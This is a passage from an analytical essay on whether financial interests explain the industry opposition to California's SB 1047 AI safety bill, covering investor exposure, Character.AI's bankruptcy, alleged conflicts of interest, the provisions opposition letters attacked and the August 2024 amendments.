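Such a change could be expensive across a whole portfolio. Andreessen Horowitz has not published the value of its AI holdings. If they were worth $10 billion, for example an average of $100 million in each of 100 companies, a 10 percent fall would cost its funds $1 billion, or 133 times the loss from the $150 million penalty. A 0.075 percent fall would match the loss from the penalty. The firm itself might lose $200 million of the $1 billion through its share of the profits, assuming its funds were otherwise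 profitable. Its yearly fees usually depend on the size of the funds rather than current share prices, although a bad result would make it harder to raise the next fund.

However, the comparison assumes a 10 percent fall in valuations, which is a guess about how other investors would react, whereas the maximum penalties can be calculated from the bill's text. If there were a 2 percent chance of such a fall, the expected loss would be $20 million.

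Prices and funding in 2024 show no obvious sign that the bill reduced them. xAI's $6 billion round closed within days of the Senate's 32–1 vote for the bill. NVCA's own figures imply that California AI startups raised an average of $32 billion a year from 2020 to 2023. In roughly the first seven months of 2024, with the bill pending for most of that time, they raised $31 billion, an annual rate of about $53 billion. Without the xAI round, the rate is still $43 billion.

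This is weak evidence against a large effect. AI was booming, and the money might have come in even faster without the bill. Investors may also have expected the bill to fail, since Bloomberg Law reported in June that Newsom had signalled he would veto any measure that overregulated AI. Startups have no daily share price to show how investors reacted to each vote. NVCA predicted that the bill would drive investment elsewhere but did not estimate how much.

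### Precedent for other states

Andreessen Horowitz's partners were also worried about what would come after SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece on the firm's website, Midha (2024) predicted that other states would follow California and that the issue would become "a national battle". Midha, a general partner who worked on the Mistral investment, wanted "zero liability at the model layer", meaning that people who misuse models should be liable and developers should not.

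Another general partner, Martin Casado, was still making a similar complaint after the veto. Fortune (2024) reported in December that he considered SB 1047 the worst of the many AI bills because it made developers liable. At the same event, the computer scientist Dawn Song counted about 600 AI proposals in 45 states over the previous year.

SB 1047 could have hurt a venture firm financially by setting a precedent for stricter laws elsewhere. If its passage had raised the chance of much stricter laws by five percentage points, and those laws would have cut the value of the firm's $10 billion in AI holdings by 10 percent, the expected loss would have been $50 million. The precedent could therefore have given the firm good financial reasons to oppose a provision that was itself only symbolic for it.

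The access route is the best supported, because startups demonstrably relied on open-weight models, but it was probably worth only tens of millions of dollars to a firm with $35 billion. The bill could plausibly have cost such a firm hundreds of millions only if it, or bills modeled on it, lowered valuations. The partners' public statements fit a concern about valuations better than a fear of penalties, but they would also fit a sincere belief that developers should not be liable for misuse. The case for a large loss rests on reasoning about investor anxiety, without a measured fall in prices to support it.

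### Character.AI

Character.AI, one of Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio companies, went bankrupt after lawsuits over its AI. Its chatbots played fictional characters and celebrities. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in it in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

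In August 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's founders, licensed the company's technology and bought out its venture investors at a valuation of around $2.5 billion, according to Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024). The company's leaders told staff that investors would receive about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the 2023 price, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. At that price, the $150 million round returned about $375 million, a gain of about $225 million in under a year and a half. Andreessen Horowitz's portion of the gain is not public. Homebrew, another investor, thanked the founders in *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024).

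The deal became public on 2 August, the date of Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener. With the deal, Character.AI stopped training its own models from scratch and switched to open ones such as Llama, which made it an example of the access route.

The first lawsuit over a user's death came that October. Families sued under existing law, with claims including negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability (Fortune, 2026). SB 1047 would almost certainly not have applied to Character.AI. The company had raised a total of $193 million before the Google deal, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, and the alleged harms to individual users fell far short of the bill's definition of critical harm.

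Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In its court papers, it put more weight on the cost of running the service. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the figures that Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, reported from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In the first eight months of 2026, computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month. Koebler notes that the company acknowledged legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy but said the business was unsustainable even without them.

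The company owed more than $50 million and began its sale with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On 4 November, the court approved procedures for further bids, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Creditors are paid before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so a sale near Disney's price would probably leave shareholders with nothing.

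The investors from 2023 had little money still at risk by then. Axios reported that none of them was keeping a stake through the Google deal, although Sarah Wang, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was to stay on the board during the transition. Unless Andreessen Horowitz bought new shares later, it made a profit on its investment. The company went bankrupt two years after the firm sold its stake.

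Liability does not necessarily hurt a venture fund. A fund that sells before the lawsuits begin can keep its gain, and the later costs fall on the remaining owners, the creditors and sometimes the buyer. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died, sued Google as well as Character.AI and its two founders (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The next large company that considers a similar deal therefore has a reason to offer less, or to ask who will pay for lawsuits. Liability would then reduce what the fund receives when it sells, even under existing law.

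### Disputed interests on both sides

*Lies and deception* criticized Li for not disclosing in her August 2024 *Fortune* essay that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in World Labs. Readers had good reason to want to know this, because the firm was leading a campaign against the bill. Casado, one of the bill's most vocal critics, was an early investor in World Labs, according to *Fei-Fei Li* (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025).

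Li does not appear to have replied to the criticism, and Andreessen Horowitz and Casado did not respond to a request for comment for the article. The investment was public by July, when news reports named the firm as a backer, including one reproduced in TechYes' *The 'godmother of AI' has a new startup already worth $1 billion*. Li had called the bill "troubling" by early June, before those reports, though her company probably already existed. World Labs was unlikely to become a covered developer. The essay should have mentioned the relationship, but the relationship is weak evidence that money determined her opinion.

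The bill's supporters faced a similar accusation. In July 2024, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm, had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that made tools for testing the safety of AI models. Gray Swan had launched publicly that week. Sanjana Friedman, who wrote the article, called it an "AI safety compliance company" and saw a potentially significant conflict of interest, since the bill would have required developers to pay for audits.

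Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor, would not become one, and had a business model that did not depend on the bill. That answers only part of the accusation, because developers would also have had to test their models before release, and a company that sells safety tests could have profited from that without auditing anyone. If two covered developers had each paid Gray Swan $1 million a year for testing, it would have earned $2 million a year. That is trivial beside a large venture fund, but it could be worth a lot to a new startup and to a founder who owns a large share of it.

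Gray Swan then announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) reported the same commitment. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, puts the AI company equity he gave away at about $20 million. He also advised xAI, which the bill would have covered, but told TIME that he held no shares in it and took a salary of $1 a year.

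His organisation's lobbying arm kept sponsoring the bill until the veto, which is fairly good evidence that the Gray Swan shares were not the reason it supported the bill.

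## Which provisions the opposition letters attacked

If money drove the opposition to SB 1047, letters from companies and investors should have focused on the provisions that would have cost them most. The best letters for testing this come from organisations with large or visible stakes: the investors Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and NVCA, the startup group Engine, and the developers Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition belongs in this group because NVCA and several technology associations signed its final letter. Academics also wrote letters, but few of them faced costs under the bill.

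This section draws on the full text of seven letters, one each from Andreessen Horowitz, Engine and OpenAI, and two each from NVCA and the Chamber's coalition. For the letters from Y Combinator, Meta, Google and Microsoft, it relies on reports by journalists and Wiener, so those letters may contain objections not listed here.

The opponents chose arguments they thought would persuade each recipient, and these may differ from what worried them. NVCA addressed its letter of 6 August to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost the state, and opened with jobs, property taxes and the tax revenue from share offerings. OpenAI (2024) reminded Wiener that Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, two senior members of his party, opposed the bill. CalChamber (2024) wrote to Newsom for the coalition on 6 September and quoted his own warning about chasing "a shiny object".

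The letters are also not fully independent of one another. Six days after signing the coalition's letter, NVCA sent Newsom its own request for a veto. Both letters contain the same sentence, a complaint that the bill "would only hamstring businesses" whose AI might defend Californians against dangerous models from elsewhere. The California Chamber of Commerce had already used that sentence in its August floor alert. NVCA's own letter named no provisions, so it adds almost nothing to the coalition's.

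### Who objected to what

| Provision | Who attacked it | Kind of cost for those authors |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and damages | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA, Engine, CalChamber's coalition | Contingent for the few covered developers; symbolic for most startups; small for investors |
| Duties over derivatives | Y Combinator, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA, Engine, CalChamber's coalition | Contingent for Meta; contingent and indirect for startups and their investors, through lost access to free models |
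| Thresholds | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Engine, CalChamber's coalition | Symbolic for nearly all startups; decisive for large developers, since every other cost depended on them |
| Perjury | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA | Symbolic for these three; contingent for executives of covered developers |
| Shutdown | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA, CalChamber's coalition | Certain but small for developers that host their models; contingent for startups that rely on them |
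| New state agency | Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA, Engine, OpenAI | Contingent, mainly through a lower fine-tuning threshold; close to symbolic for OpenAI |
| Audits and safety tests | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Engine | Certain for Meta once it trained a covered model; symbolic for most startups |
| Cloud customer checks | CalChamber's coalition | Certain but small for cloud operators; symbolic for other members |
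| Whistleblower protection | Nobody | Contingent for covered developers |
| State instead of federal action | Andreessen Horowitz, NVCA, Engine, OpenAI, CalChamber's coalition | No cost of its own, though without a state law there would have been no costs at all |

Google is missing from the table because its best-known complaint was about the whole bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the company warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

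The duties over derivatives drew objections from six authors, more than any other provision did. Here the objections do match the financial stakes. Meta's largest contingent cost was liability for copies of its models that it could not control, and the best-supported way the bill could have hurt startups and their investors was by reducing the supply of free models.

The coalition still overstated what those duties were. In its letters of 23 August and 6 September, it described a stranger fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer never had, and compared the developer to an engine manufacturer who is "automatically liable" when someone else builds a dangerous car. By then the bill required only reasonable care. The coalition knew this, because it asked in the same letters whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if some possibility of critical harm remained.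 It could be, since negligence law does not require anyone to eliminate a risk, just as it does not require car makers to stop selling cars because some drivers will crash.

Few of the letters objected to routine compliance costs. Only the coalition attacked the customer checks, and only Andreessen Horowitz attacked the annual audit by name. None of the seven complete letters mentions the fees that the June text allowed the new agency to charge developers for its running costs. This fits estimates for similar laws, which put routine compliance at around 1 percent or less of the cost of a training run. A company with limited time to lobby would reasonably ignore an expense of that size.

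Andreessen Horowitz's one concrete objection to the audits was that competitors could use a public records request to obtain the confidential information in them. The final text exempted the audit report and the safety protocol from such requests, according to the official digest on the legislation site LegiPlex.

The firm's objection to the agency was weaker. The firm pointed out that courts sometimes use nonbinding guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, and feared that an advisory committee's guidelines for open-source models would be used against their developers in this way. But in the June text, those guidelines were for models that could not cause or enable critical harm, so the committee would not have been advising the developers most at risk of a lawsuit.

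The coalition called the thresholds too broad, but also too narrow because cheaper models could be dangerous. Financial interest does not explain this second complaint, since covering cheaper models would have imposed the bill's costs on more of the technology companies that the coalition represented. The argument makes more sense as an attempt to persuade Governor Newsom, who used a version of it in his veto message three weeks later.

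### The perjury clause

The June version required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, assess the risk that the developer's protocol would not prevent them, and explain how the officer had checked compliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the full clause in its analysis.

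Y Combinator attacked this clause in a letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. The letter claimed that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). More than 140 founders signed it. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter "bubbled up" from founders in under 48 hours, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

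*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, added that perjury carries up to four years in prison. The page quotes an example from Dean Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball wrote that the chatbot's developer might face an investigation for perjury.

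Wiener called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath, and that the same rule applies to tax returns and driver's licence applications. He was right that neither a wrong prediction about a model nor the harm the model causes is perjury. In Ball's example, nobody at the company has sworn to anything false, so there is no perjury, whatever the hacker does with the email.

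a16z had described the risk more accurately on its website, where it warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could lead to jail. In its August letter, the firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct and made a different argument. Officers would have to make "judgment calls" about which risks to include and how to describe them. An officer who left out some terrible but improbable outcome might later face prosecution. Lawyers would therefore advise their clients to list every imaginable danger, which would make the certificates longer and less informative. The firm cited research on financial disclosures that had found a similar effect.

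The prediction about lawyers is persuasive, but the fear of prosecution is less so. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false, which is difficult when the statement is an estimate of risk. The fear does have some basis, because Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a lie. An officer could avoid that problem by writing "our tests found no such ability" instead of "the model has no such ability".

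Andreessen Horowitz also complained that developers would have to swear to a product's risks before releasing it, but the June text required the first certificate within 30 days after release.

The certification clause had an expected cost of practically zero for the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter, because few of them would ever have trained a covered model and had a certificate to sign. A covered developer would have paid lawyers to review its certificate. If the review took 300 hours a year at $1,000 an hour, it would cost $300,000, or about 0.2 percent of a $139 million training run.

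The clause may have mattered more to executives than to their companies, though. A company can pay an executive's legal bills, but the executive would have to serve any prison sentence, and executives help decide what their company lobbies against. The risk of prison is also easier to explain to founders than a duty of care over derivatives, which probably helped Y Combinator collect so many signatures in two days. After the legislature removed the clause, CalChamber described it as one of the issues "at the edges of the bill".

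### Quotations from deleted text

On 6 August, NVCA wrote to the Appropriations Committee, objecting that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a "hazardous capability". The bill's current version, dated 3 July, no longer contained that requirement. In June, the legislature had replaced hazardous capability with the risk of causing or enabling critical harm. The version of 5 June had already replaced the "reasonably exclude" wording with "reasonable assurance", which fell short of certainty.

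NVCA also described the penalty incorrectly. It gave fines of up to 10 and 30 percent of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, which was accurate in June. The base had since changed to the cost of computing power, a change that must have come with the July amendments. Andreessen Horowitz had given the correct base four days before NVCA's letter. NVCA also placed the new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, although the June amendments had moved it to another agency.

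Using the outdated base made the penalty look larger. Suppose a developer spends $139 million on compute for its final training run, another $139 million on experiments and $60 million on data. Ten percent of the total is about $34 million, while the penalty under the July text would be about $14 million.

These errors probably came from reusing old material. In April, CalChamber (2024) quoted the same penalty wording and called the penalties "excessively harsh", a phrase NVCA repeated in August. NVCA's closing paragraph also closely matches a passage that Chamber of Progress quotes from a letter by other groups, including the warning of a "chilling effect" and the hopes for medicine and science.

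A trade group that expected its members to lose money from a penalty would normally check how the state would calculate it. NVCA apparently did not, so its letter is poor evidence that the size of the penalty worried its members. The objection could still have been sincere, though. The bill kept the penalty, with the same percentages, and Andreessen Horowitz quoted the current clause correctly.

The coalition made a similar mistake about cloud companies. In August and September, it quoted a requirement to predict whether a customer intended to use a cluster "to deploy a covered model". The June amendments had changed "deploy" to "train", and the final text kept the change. The older wording could have required cloud companies to ask about customers who only wanted to run a model, so the coalition was attacking a broader duty than the one the legislature passed.

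Engine wrote on 6 August that certifying a model as safe before training would be "guesswork at best". This complaint was only partly out of date. An earlier version of the bill had let developers avoid most of its duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce had called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed it in June. However, developers still had to write a safety protocol before training, and under the July version that protocol was still meant to provide reasonable assurance, even though developers could not yet know the results of the tests it described.

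### Silence on whistleblowers

Existing law mainly protected employees who reported that their employer had broken the law. SB 1047 would also have protected employees of covered developers who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had done nothing illegal. It would have stopped companies from using contracts to prevent such reports.

The Markup reported on 12 August that the large technology companies had said little about these protections, even in the lengthy letters Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers. The seven complete letters contain no objection to them either. Google declined to comment on the provisions, and Meta declined to make its California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, available. OpenAI referred The Markup to an earlier statement that its own policy protected employees' right to raise concerns.

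One explanation is that the protections, including a notice of employees' rights and an anonymous way to report concerns, cost very little to provide. But they could have made other provisions more expensive by helping the Attorney General discover violations. If a violation would bring a $14 million penalty and the chance that the state discovers it rises from 20 to 40 percent, the expected penalty doubles from $2.8 million to $5.6 million. Companies that worried about penalties therefore had a reason to worry about whistleblowers too, unless they were confident they would comply.

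Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly.

Another explanation is that opposing the protections would have been embarrassing. Vox had recently reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company or lose stock options that could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI removed those terms, but a public letter against whistleblower protection would have reminded people of the story. Timing may also explain part of Meta's silence, since it wrote to Wiener in June and the legislature expanded the protections after a committee recommendation that month, but it cannot explain why the August letters also omitted the protections.

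Embarrassment seems the most likely reason for the omission, although the evidence does not rule out indifference. If companies leave out objections that would make them look bad, a provision's absence from the letters does not show that complying with it would have cost little. Companies also have a reason to emphasise sympathetic victims, such as a startup founder facing prison, even if their main concern is something else. They may have told legislators something different in private.

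### The case for federal law

OpenAI used most of its 21 August letter to argue that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. It had more reason than most opponents to discuss individual provisions, because the bill would very probably have covered it. But it mentioned safety protocols and enforcement by the Attorney General mainly to argue that states should not manage risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It did not complain about penalties or audits.

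A safety test costs the same whether California or Congress requires it, but OpenAI's position would have spared it all of the bill's costs until Congress acted. The three federal bills it supported would, by its description, have backed the new US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and improved AI education. Its letter does not describe any of them as requiring audits or imposing penalties on developers. A company could have written this letter to avoid SB 1047's costs without objecting to any of the provisions that imposed them.

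OpenAI could also have written its letter sincerely. The federal government has most of the expertise on nuclear and biological weapons, and OpenAI argued that states would compete with the government for a small number of experts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had no models of its own to test, also urged Newsom in August not to let California rush the bill through.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce far more than it benefited California. It also wrote that the bill would not apply to developers elsewhere, so companies could escape it by leaving the state. These claims weaken each other, since a law that doesn't apply to developers in other states burdens interstate commerce less. If the second claim is true, the bill could not have cost any developer more than the price of moving. Wiener answered that the bill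 applied to any company doing business in California. The firm replied that this was not in the bill's text.

### What uncertainty costs

A provision with a small penalty can still change how companies behave. A company that does not know what the law requires may hire lawyers, buy insurance or postpone a product, and pay for this even if nobody ever sues. Several opponents made a version of this argument. Andreessen Horowitz expected vague terms to have a "chilling effect" until courts had interpreted them. Meta objected that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner.

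A two-week delay by cautious lawyers would cost a developer about $38 million in revenue on a model that would bring in $1 billion a year. That is nearly three times the maximum penalty of $14 million for a first violation involving a model just over the compute threshold.

The bill's compute and cost thresholds were precise enough to make its loose definition of artificial intelligence harmless. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the definition used undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence", and might cover ordinary tools. Y Combinator feared that a court could apply the bill to "pedestrian software". But a court would also have needed to find that the software took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The vagueness of "unreasonable risk" was not harmless, because no number limited what the phrase might mean for a company whose model was covered.

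Some of the uncertainty predated the bill, because developers already had a duty of reasonable care under negligence law. The largest developers had also promised the White House to test their models for safety, and OpenAI wrote that these commitments "reinforced our existing practices". A company that already tests carefully should need less extra time to comply with a testing law. It would still have to pay lawyers to check that its tests satisfied the state, and it could not revise a statute as easily as a voluntary promise.

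The letters give almost no figures for what the bill would cost. Andreessen Horowitz cited its $35 billion in committed capital, the penalty percentages and California's rank among states for new technology businesses, but it did not estimate what a startup would spend on lawyers or audits. NVCA counted startups and the money they had raised. Engine and OpenAI did not estimate the bill's cost. None of the seven letters mentions insurance.

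In April, CalChamber accurately wrote that the penalties "could amount to many millions". In September, the coalition warned that the bill could cost the state "tens of millions of dollars" in lost tax revenue, a small sum for a state that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That estimate covered California's losses, although the coalition's members were much better placed to estimate their own.

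The letters may lack cost estimates for innocent reasons. No insurer had priced this kind of liability, and companies may not want competitors to know their legal budgets or release schedules. But a rough estimate was possible. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X gave a yearly cost for a proposed federal reporting rule that was unlikely to apply to the company. Andreessen Horowitz had nearly 100 AI companies in its funds and could have asked a few of them what they expected to spend. The argument from uncertainty is therefore plausible, but legislators could not tell from these letters whether the cost was $100,000 or $100 million.

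The argument from precedent is harder still to test. Engine called the bill "a significant step" towards a patchwork of conflicting rules, and OpenAI and NVCA also warned of one. If other states had copied SB 1047 with small differences, developers would have had to satisfy several sets of auditors and lawyers. But opponents can say that another state might copy any provision and make it stricter, so if that possibility alone counts as a cost, no provision is symbolic.

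SB 1047 was also less novel than some of the opposition letters implied. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, with a compute threshold one-tenth of SB 1047's, so a developer selling in Europe would have had to do some of the same work anyway.

A better test is whether an opponent proposed changes, because a company that fears a particular cost can usually name an amendment that would remove it. Wiener wrote on 1 July that he had asked Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz for detailed proposals and received none. A month later, Andreessen Horowitz urged him to "seriously reconsider" the perjury clause but offered no replacement wording. McKinley told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The coalition told Newsom that there was "no fixing this bill".

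Firms that mainly feared a precedent would behave this way, because even a milder law would set one. So would firms that opposed any regulation of AI developers, regardless of its cost to them. Engine's letter was somewhat more specific. It supported the public computing cluster, pointed to another bill that could create one, and argued that the state should regulate harmful outputs or high-risk uses instead of models. That approach would have removed the bill's costs for developers and shifted some of those costs to the companies that use their models, including the startups Engine represents.

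## Whether opposition changed after the August 2024 amendments

Anthropic proposed detailed changes, and Wiener accepted many of them. He announced amendments on 15 August 2024, when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that removed or weakened several provisions opponents had attacked earlier in the summer. An opponent who cared mainly about one of those provisions should have become less hostile once it was removed.

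### The old and new wording

The legislature had been considering a 3 July version of SB 1047 before the bill was amended on 19 August and again on 22 August, according to the version history at FastDemocracy. The last column of the table is a rough estimate for a developer with one covered model that cost $139 million to train.

| Provision | Text of 3 July | Final text | Change in expected yearly cost |
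|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | For any breach from 2026 | Only if the breach causes harm or theft, or poses an imminent threat | −$700,000 |
| Injunction | Only after harm or theft, or for an imminent threat | No such condition | +$100,000 |
| Compliance document | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement | −$150,000 |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, which could charge fees | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member board | −$2 million |
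| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | −$50,000 |
| Fine-tuning that creates a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, at a cost above $10 million | None |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026 | +$1 million in 2026 and 2027 |
| Damages | No cap | No cap | None, apart from the new standard |

Under the July text, reproduced at FastDemocracy, a developer that reported an incident a day late could have owed 10 percent of its compute cost, or $14 million, even if nobody was hurt. If the chance of such a penalty was 5 percent a year, its expected cost was $700,000. Under the earlier assumptions about accidents, a penalty after actual harm had an expected cost of about $10,000. The amendment therefore removed almost 99 percent of the developer's expected penalties, or about 93 percent if the chance of a penalty without harm was 1 percent instead of 5.

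The final text, also at FastDemocracy, made the rule on injunctions harsher by no longer requiring harm or an imminent threat. Assuming again that a month-long order would cost the developer $100 million in revenue, the wider power would cancel the whole saving on penalties if it raised the chance of such an order by 0.7 percentage points a year. If a report were late, a judge would probably just order the developer to file it, so the table assumes an increase of only 0.1 percentage points.

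Developers saved the most from the removal of the Frontier Model Division's fees, which opponents had not addressed in their letters. If the division had spent $10 million a year and split the cost among five developers, each would have paid $2 million a year. The official digest of the final bill mentions no such fees. But the amendments also moved the start of audits two years earlier, which added $2 million in total at an assumed $1 million per audit.

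Before the amendments, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The amendments required "reasonable care" instead, which concerns the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a careful developer whose model still caused a disaster had a better defence. If the new standard lowered the state's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it saved the developer 0.001 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $50,000 a year. The ban on risky releases now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause critical harm, rather than that it "can". But the amendments also extended the ban to a company's internal use of a model for anything beyond training and evaluation.

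Removing the penalty of perjury saved perhaps half of the $300,000 that lawyers might have charged to review the certificate, since a senior officer still had to sign a similar statement. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning saved nothing at 2024 prices, because fine-tuning with enough operations to be covered already cost far more than that. But the floor protected small companies if the state later lowered the operation count. For a startup with a one-in-fifty chance of being classed as a developer under a lower count, and compliance costs of $1 million a year, that protection was worth $20,000 a year.

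Cloud companies also benefited. The July text applied the same percentage penalty to everyone who broke the bill's rules, so a cloud company that failed to check a customer could have owed $14 million over that customer's $139 million model. The final text reduced this to $50,000 for a first violation.

The developer in the table saves a total of about $1.8 million a year while the early audits last and $2.8 million a year afterwards, or between 1 and 2 percent of what it spent on training. The probabilities are invented, but the savings would have to be many times larger to matter much to a company this size. The amendments hardly changed the least likely and most ruinous cost, uncapped damages after a catastrophe.

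### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) sent its requested changes on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all of the changes. If the legislature made only some of them, the company might or might not support the bill.

Anthropic's main request was to replace most pre-harm enforcement with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it, and the state could act against those that lied about it, but each company would decide what its protocol contained. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that because safety testing was still a matter of research, regulators might enforce the wrong methods, while a developer that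 expected to pay for a disaster would look for methods that worked.

Anthropic was thus asking the state to keep the largest contingent cost in the bill, which is some evidence that it was not simply trying to pay as little as possible. But Anthropic was conceding less than it seems, because developers already faced much of that liability under negligence law. Liability for misuse would also have affected Meta more than Anthropic.

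Wiener met several of the requests in full. He removed the perjury clause and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. He also deleted a section that would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. Another change fixed wording in the July text that might have prevented outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

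Other requests led to compromises. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds but not lower them. The legislature removed the division but still let the agency lower the thresholds. Anthropic also suggested that fine-tuning should create a new covered model only if it cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a model as expensive as Grok-3, the threshold would have been about $64 million. The legislature adopted only the $10 million figure and kept the operation count.

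The bill kept its checks on cloud customers, its broad whistleblower protections and its catch-all category of other grave harms. Developers still had 72 hours to report an incident, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was roughly halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. It believed, but was not certain, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and it considered the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself. It still worried about the state's power to issue binding rules for auditors, and it called injunctions before harm "a vector for overreach". Anthropic wrote that the Attorney General "retains" the power to seek such injunctions, but the July text had allowed them only for an imminent threat.

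In its July letter, Anthropic had suggested how far it would move if it got half the changes it wanted, and it moved about that far. It did not fully endorse a California bill until a year later, when it backed SB 53 (Anthropic, 2025).

### How the opponents responded

Anthropic had also blamed much of the opposition on provisions that were not essential to safety, and thought that removing them could broaden support. It expected its deterrence model to appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could ignore dangers they did not believe in and pay only if they turned out to be wrong. Wiener said the amendments had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*), but the best-known opponents disagreed.

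Y Combinator is the clearest case, because the legislature entirely removed the perjury clause, its most prominent objection. In the summer its founders had warned that developers could go to jail. On 26 September its chief executive, Garry Tan, still asked Newsom for a veto, at the urging of the firm's head of public policy, according to Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024). Removing the clause would have given the founders a reason to change their minds if they sincerely feared prison, but not if their concerns were purely financial, since it had cost them practically nothing. The clause was probably a useful argument for Y Combinator and a minor part of why it opposed the bill. By then the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) had written that the amended bill was less likely to affect AI startups, at least in the near term.

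Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called the amendments "window dressing" in a post quoted by SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. This was unfair to the changes his firm had in effect asked for, including the removal of the perjury clause. The fine-tuning floor also dealt with the threshold change most likely to hurt the firm's smaller companies. But Casado was close to right financially, since a fund that owned 5 percent of the developer in the table would have gained at most $140,000 a year from the amendments. The firm still faced larger risks through the supply of open-weight models and the valuations of startups. After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth, and freedom to compute", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

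CalChamber told Newsom on behalf of its coalition that it would be a mistake to think the amendments had significantly improved the bill. The only change it named was the removal of the perjury provision. It still attacked the checks on cloud customers, without acknowledging that the penalty for a first mistake had fallen from millions of dollars to $50,000. NVCA did not mention the amendments in its own request for a veto.

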